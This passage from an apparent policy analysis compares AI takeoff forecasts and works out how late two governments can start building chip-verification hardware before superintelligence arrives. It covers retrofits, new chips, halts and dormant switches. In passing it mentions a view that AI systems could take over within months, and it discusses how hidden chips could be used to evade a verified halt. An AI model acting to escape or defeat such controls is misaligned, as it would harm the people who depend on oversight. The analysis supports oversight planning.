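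Once AI does the coding, further gains come mostly from research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and learning from experiments. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, but good ideas become harder to find. If taste improves fast enough, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before, and takeoff can be over within months. With Lifland's median settings, taste alone doesn't improve research speed fast enough for this, and each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the last. In 38 percent of his simulations, however, the doublings get faster. Unlike the AI 2027 forecast, this model also includes growth in the supply of chips, so AI can still reach superintelligence when the feedback from taste is weak, though more slowly.

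In Lifland's simulations, AI progresses from the Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year in 26 percent of runs and in under three years in 43 percent. His own forecast raises these figures to 30 and 60 percent, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project lowered its probability of the fastest takeoffs after it began counting the time developers need to train a new model before they benefit from a better algorithm. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, also set a minimum takeoff of six months in a quarter of his simulations, to allow for delays the takeoff model might miss. He thought automated chip production would make takeoffs of five years or more quite unlikely.

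The November update changed the expected start much more. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the AI developer Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4 percent.

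These forecasters all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will match or outperform leading human experts at nearly all intellectual work before 2028. These forecasts imply a good chance that both milestones fall within a single year.

### Davidson and Houlden: years of progress in months

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden estimate how many years of AI progress at recent rates would fit into the period after AI has fully automated AI research. They do not estimate when superintelligence will arrive. Their model starts with each human researcher replaced by 30 AI systems, each as capable as that person and thinking 30 times as fast. This starting point is probably closer to AI 2027's superhuman coder than to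 its superhuman researcher.

The supply of chips stays constant, so all progress comes from better software. Better software makes the AI researchers more productive, and they improve the software further. The length of each doubling of software efficiency, compared with the one before, is

2^(p(1/r − 1)).

The parameter r measures how much progress research effort produces, and p measures how well extra researchers can work in parallel. Each doubling takes less time than the last only if r is above 1. Davidson and Houlden's median for r is 1.2. With an illustrative p of 0.5, each doubling would take about 6 percent less time. If r were 0.8, each would take about 9 percent more. In the full model, r also falls as software approaches its physical limit.

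They estimate that automation would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in recent years, with a median of 8. Since they attribute half of recent AI progress to software, matching three years of overall progress through software alone would require six years' worth of software progress. At a steady 8 times the recent pace, that would take nine months. Fitting it into four months would require an average of 18 times the recent pace.

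The full simulation gives about a 60 percent chance that at least three years of progress fit into one year, and about a 40 percent chance that they fit into four months. For ten years of progress, the chances are about 20 percent for one year and 10 percent for four months. Davidson and Houlden stress that these figures depend heavily on guesswork. Their assumptions include a conservative one, that developers get no new chips, and an optimistic one, that nobody pauses for safety checks or legal review.

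### METR's model and the case for a slow takeoff

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) uses a model with 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. METR's model forecasts when AI will do nearly all AI research, but not how long it would then take to reach superintelligence. Its assumptions still help explain why takeoff could be slow.

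In this model, if AI does a fraction f of the research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies the effective research workforce by 1/(1 − f). At 99 percent automation, the workforce is effectively 100 times as large. But research also needs chips for experiments. With the model's settings and a fixed supply of chips, this increase in labor makes research only about 1.6 to 5 times as productive.

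Automation also approaches 100 percent gradually in the model. In early 2026, the model had software efficiency growing fivefold a year and computing power growing 2.6-fold, for a combined 13-fold. If that rate stayed constant, moving from 50 to 99 percent automation would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years, depending on how readily better AI translates into automated tasks.

The case for a slow takeoff is that even a million AI researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish on a limited number of chips. As the easy improvements run out, each gain needs more experiments. New algorithms also have to be used in new training runs before they help anyone. According to Forethought, Erdil and Barnett doubt that a software explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms. If they are right, takeoff might begin with a few fast months, after which progress would again depend on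 chip deliveries. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) is also skeptical of a rapid takeoff.

Recent evidence weakens the case that automation will arrive slowly. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's August 2026 report that AI was completing 26 percent of the company's internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. METR's measure of automation isn't identical, but in its model a rise that large would take about two years at the 13-fold rate, even with the fastest settings.

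That evidence is less informative about what happens after automation. Experiments could still slow progress once AIs have taken over research from people, and Lifland's December forecast gave a 40 percent chance that the transition to superintelligence would take more than three years.

| Forecast | Starts at | Ends at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | Median 13 months; 80% range from 3 months to over 70 years |
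| AI Futures Project, December 2025, Lifland's view | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | 30% under 1 year; 60% under 3 years |
| Forethought, August 2025 | Full automation of AI research | Three years of progress at recent rates | About 60% within 1 year; about 40% within 4 months |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | No fixed start | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
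| METR, February 2026 | No fixed start | 99% automation of AI research | Median 2032 |

### The two schedules on one calendar

According to the published estimates, if A and B begin serious work in January 2027, retrofits would be finished between 2028 and 2031, and new chips with built-in verification would be widespread between 2029 and 2035.

Even the fastest retrofit would therefore finish at the end of the year in which Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher to emerge. By then there would be a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI had matched top human experts at virtually everything. The slower retrofits would finish up to three years later.

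The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects expert-level AI in every field by 2030 and thinks it could plausibly arrive in 2027. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he writes that early that year he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. If expert-level AI arrives in 2030, the latest date he expects, several of the retrofit estimates would be early enough, but most of the estimates for new chips would not. If AI research instead reaches 99 percent automation in 2032, as in METR's median case, every retrofit estimate and about half of the range for new chips would be early enough.

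### How much of the takeoff is usable

A and B may not have the whole takeoff to get verification working. It has to work before AI becomes too dangerous for an agreement to contain or one side gains a decisive lead, and either could happen well before superintelligence. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

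Better software also makes cheating easier to hide. Three years of progress correspond to about a thousandfold gain in effective compute, so a developer could do with 10 chips what used to take 10,000. A hundredfold gain would cut the violation in A and B's example from 10,000 chips to 100. At a steady pace, the hundredfold gain comes after eight months if the thousandfold gain takes a year, and in less than three months if the thousandfold gain takes four. Six months is therefore a reasonable working figure for the usable part of a fast takeoff, although it might be half that.

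### The latest start date

The date by which work must begin follows from three quantities:

latest start = onset + usable time − lead time.

The onset is the date of the milestone at which takeoff begins. Suppose it comes in mid-2028, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). With six usable months after the onset, the hardware must be ready by January 2029. A three-year retrofit had to start in January 2026 to meet that deadline, so A and B have already missed their start date by 11 months. A one-year retrofit could start as late as January 2028.

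The table repeats the calculation for other onsets, always with six usable months. Six years is near the middle of Petrie and Aarne's range for new chips.

| Onset of takeoff | Hardware needed by | Start for a 1-year retrofit | Start for a 3-year retrofit | Start for new chips taking 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2027 | January 2028 | January 2027 | January 2025 | January 2022 |
| Mid-2028 | January 2029 | January 2028 | January 2026 | January 2023 |
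| Mid-2030 | January 2031 | January 2030 | January 2028 | January 2025 |
| Mid-2032 | January 2033 | January 2032 | January 2030 | January 2027 |

The November forecasts make the first row look more plausible than it did in the spring. In that row, a one-year retrofit has to start next month, and any slower option is already too late. New chips would be ready in time only in the last row, and only if work also began next month.

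Waiting until takeoff begins to start work on the hardware would be too risky. On Lifland's December 2025 figures, a one-year retrofit begun when the Automated Coder arrived would have a 70 percent chance of being finished before superintelligence, and a three-year retrofit would have a 40 percent chance. Both probabilities are optimistic because they depend on the entire takeoff being usable for the retrofit.

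An early onset may also mean a short takeoff. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, 17 percent of all runs had feedback at least as strong as in AI 2027, compared with 35 percent of runs that reached a superhuman coder in 2027. Kokotajlo isn't sure about this link, and thinks a late onset could bring an extremely fast takeoff because developers would have accumulated vast numbers of chips by then. In that case, A and B would have more time to prepare before the takeoff but less time to react once it began.

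### A takeoff on chips that are already installed

New chips can help only if they make up most of the fleet when takeoff begins. In Davidson and Houlden's model, the entire software explosion takes place on a fixed set of chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland focused on software because developers can use a better algorithm almost at once, while a better chip takes a long time to produce in quantity.

A major design change requested from Nvidia now would reach customers around the end of 2029. If takeoff began in mid-2028 and lasted a year and a half, it would end as the first of those chips arrived. Even if every new chip had the verification function starting a year before takeoff, older chips without it would still supply 40 percent of computing power when takeoff began, assuming that the total stock of computing power doubles every nine months.

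Built-in verification is more useful in a slow takeoff. If AI researchers have to wait for more chips, the newest chips will do much of the dangerous work, and A and B will have several years to change their design. A function that reaches the market in 2030 could then still matter a great deal. Retrofits are useful in both fast and slow takeoffs because they cover chips already in data centers when takeoff begins. In a fast takeoff, retrofits and human inspectors are the only realistic options.

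### Using AI to build the hardware faster

AI could speed up some stages of the hardware work much more than others. Suppose that half of a three-year retrofit is design, programming and analysis, and the other half is fabrication, installation, attack tests by people and negotiation. If AI made the first half ten times as fast, the total would fall from 36 months to about 20. For an onset in mid-2028, the latest start would move from January 2026 to May 2027, which A and B could still meet. But if AI made the first half only 1.7 times as fast, as Lifland and colleagues estimate for AI progress at Anthropic today, the project would take almost 29 months and would have had to start by August 2026.

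AI will probably not make this work ten times as fast until takeoff is close or has already begun. By then, most of the usable time may be gone. A and B could do better by starting now with the AI they have and handing over more of the work as AI improves. They would need access to the best models, but AI companies might prefer to use their limited computing power for their own research.

Lifland expects automation to reach chip production and the rest of the economy too, and thinks a year might be enough for a substantial effect. If robots and better-run factories also shortened fabrication and installation, the second half of the schedule, a retrofit could be finished in time in a takeoff of two or three years. A takeoff lasting a few months would leave little time to build the robots.

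If AI finished the design in two months but attackers using AI found a serious flaw every few weeks, fixing the flaws would use up most of the time saved. Neither side would want to install the device in millions of servers until the attacks stopped succeeding.

### Stopping the clock with a halt

So far, the calculation assumes that takeoff continues while engineers work on the hardware. A and B could instead stop frontier AI research first and verify the stop with inspectors, seals and power meters. Developers at declared sites would then make no further progress toward superintelligence. The remaining danger would be a secret project on hidden chips, so the formula becomes

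latest start = date of the halt + time a secret project needs − lead time.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, recommends an agreement of this kind between the United States and China but does not forecast one. In the scenario, the agreement delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the verification technology takes one to two years to get ready, and inspectors find 98.5 percent of existing chips. A country that hid the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion with those chips.

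If that estimate is right, a halt removes almost all of the time pressure. If the halt began in January 2028 and a secret project needed at least ten years to succeed, work on a three-year retrofit could start as late as January 2035. Even work on new chips that took eight years could start as late as January 2030.

The estimate depends heavily on how many chips stay hidden. The world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and 1.5 percent of them is about 300,000. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that roughly a million are missing, or about 5 percent. If the time a secret project needs falls in proportion to its computing power, a project that would take a decade with 1.5 percent of the chips would take about three years with 5 percent. Engineers would then have to start a three-year retrofit on the day of the halt to finish in time.

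The decade also applies to an intelligence explosion, a much bigger project than breaking A and B's cap. If 300,000 hidden chips could work together, they would reach 10²⁵ operations in about a day. A halt therefore gives A years if it fears that B will secretly reach superintelligence, but hardly any time if it thinks one run over the cap could be catastrophic.

The timing of the halt also matters. If B has already built a superhuman AI researcher, it could keep a copy and run it on hidden chips, and its secret project would start much further ahead. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for training such an AI, and maybe the model itself, if an American company built one soon. A halt in 2027 might therefore leave far more time to deploy verification hardware than the same halt a year later.

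Slowing down is much less effective than stopping. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in their own research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests this idea in the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model and finds that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In the case with an onset in mid-2028, four more months would move the latest start date for a three-year retrofit from January to May 2026.

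Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the United States' lead over China. An American pause would not stop Chinese developers, so how long the United States could wait for China to join would depend on the size of the US lead.

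A halt must also last until the hardware is ready. Astral Codex Ten notes that the START nuclear agreements lasted for decades, while the Iran nuclear deal barely survived two years. An agreement as short-lived as the Iran deal would end before a three-year retrofit was complete. A short lead time is therefore still valuable once a halt has begun, because it reduces how long the halt must hold without the hardware.

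### Installing functions before anyone needs them

Chipmakers and data center owners could install verification functions years in advance and leave them switched off. A and B would then only need to agree on the rules, exchange keys and turn the functions on. If activation took three months, they could decide in October 2028 and be ready by January 2029.

The political decision can wait that long, but engineers would still have had to start a three-year retrofit in January 2026. Building the verification function into new chips early lets engineering begin while governments are still undecided, and it leaves fewer chips to retrofit. If every chip sold in the 18 months before takeoff had the function, older chips without it would supply only a quarter of computing power when takeoff begins.

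Some functions are easier to leave dormant than others. A chip that can sign its identity will work just as well if nobody asks for a signature for three years. But a usage log that starts recording only at activation can't show what the chip did earlier, so it would miss a forbidden model trained the month before. With an operating license, A and B may have to agree on who holds the keys before the chips are made.

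Dormant functions also carry a political risk. A hidden switch that the US government could turn on in a crisis would confirm the fears of backdoors that China raised over Nvidia's H20, and Chinese owners might avoid the chips or try to disable the function. Jointly designed functions with published plans would be more acceptable, but joint design takes time. Attackers would also have years to study a dormant function before anyone relied on it, so the hardware should allow for repairs.

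### Which assumption matters most

The table changes one assumption at a time in the case with an onset in mid-2028, six usable months and a three-year retrofit.

| Change | Latest start | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | January 2026 | None |
| Onset in mid-2027 | January 2025 | 1 year earlier |
| Onset in mid-2032 | January 2030 | 4 years later |
| Three usable years | July 2028 | 2.5 years later |
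| 60-day wait for each new model | May 2026 | 4 months later |
| AI does half the work ten times as fast | May 2027 | 16 months later |
| One-year retrofit | January 2028 | 2 years later |
| New chips taking six years | January 2023 | 3 years earlier |
| Halt in January 2028, secret project needs three years | January 2028 | 2 years later |
| Halt in January 2028, secret project needs ten years | January 2035 | 9 years later |

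An effective halt changes the latest start date most. Without one, the onset date and the choice of mechanism matter about equally. Moving the onset from mid-2027 to mid-2032 makes the latest start date five years later, and so does choosing a one-year retrofit over new chips that take six years. A and B can choose the mechanism, but they have little control over the onset unless they slow AI research.

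The last two rows differ by seven years only because, in the rough calculation above, a secret project takes longer if 1.5 percent of chips stay hidden than if 5 percent do. Making half the engineering ten times as fast saves only 16 months. A government with limited money and staff might therefore gain more time by tracing chips now than by speeding up the hardware design, although it would still need the hardware if an agreement that lets the chips run replaced the halt.
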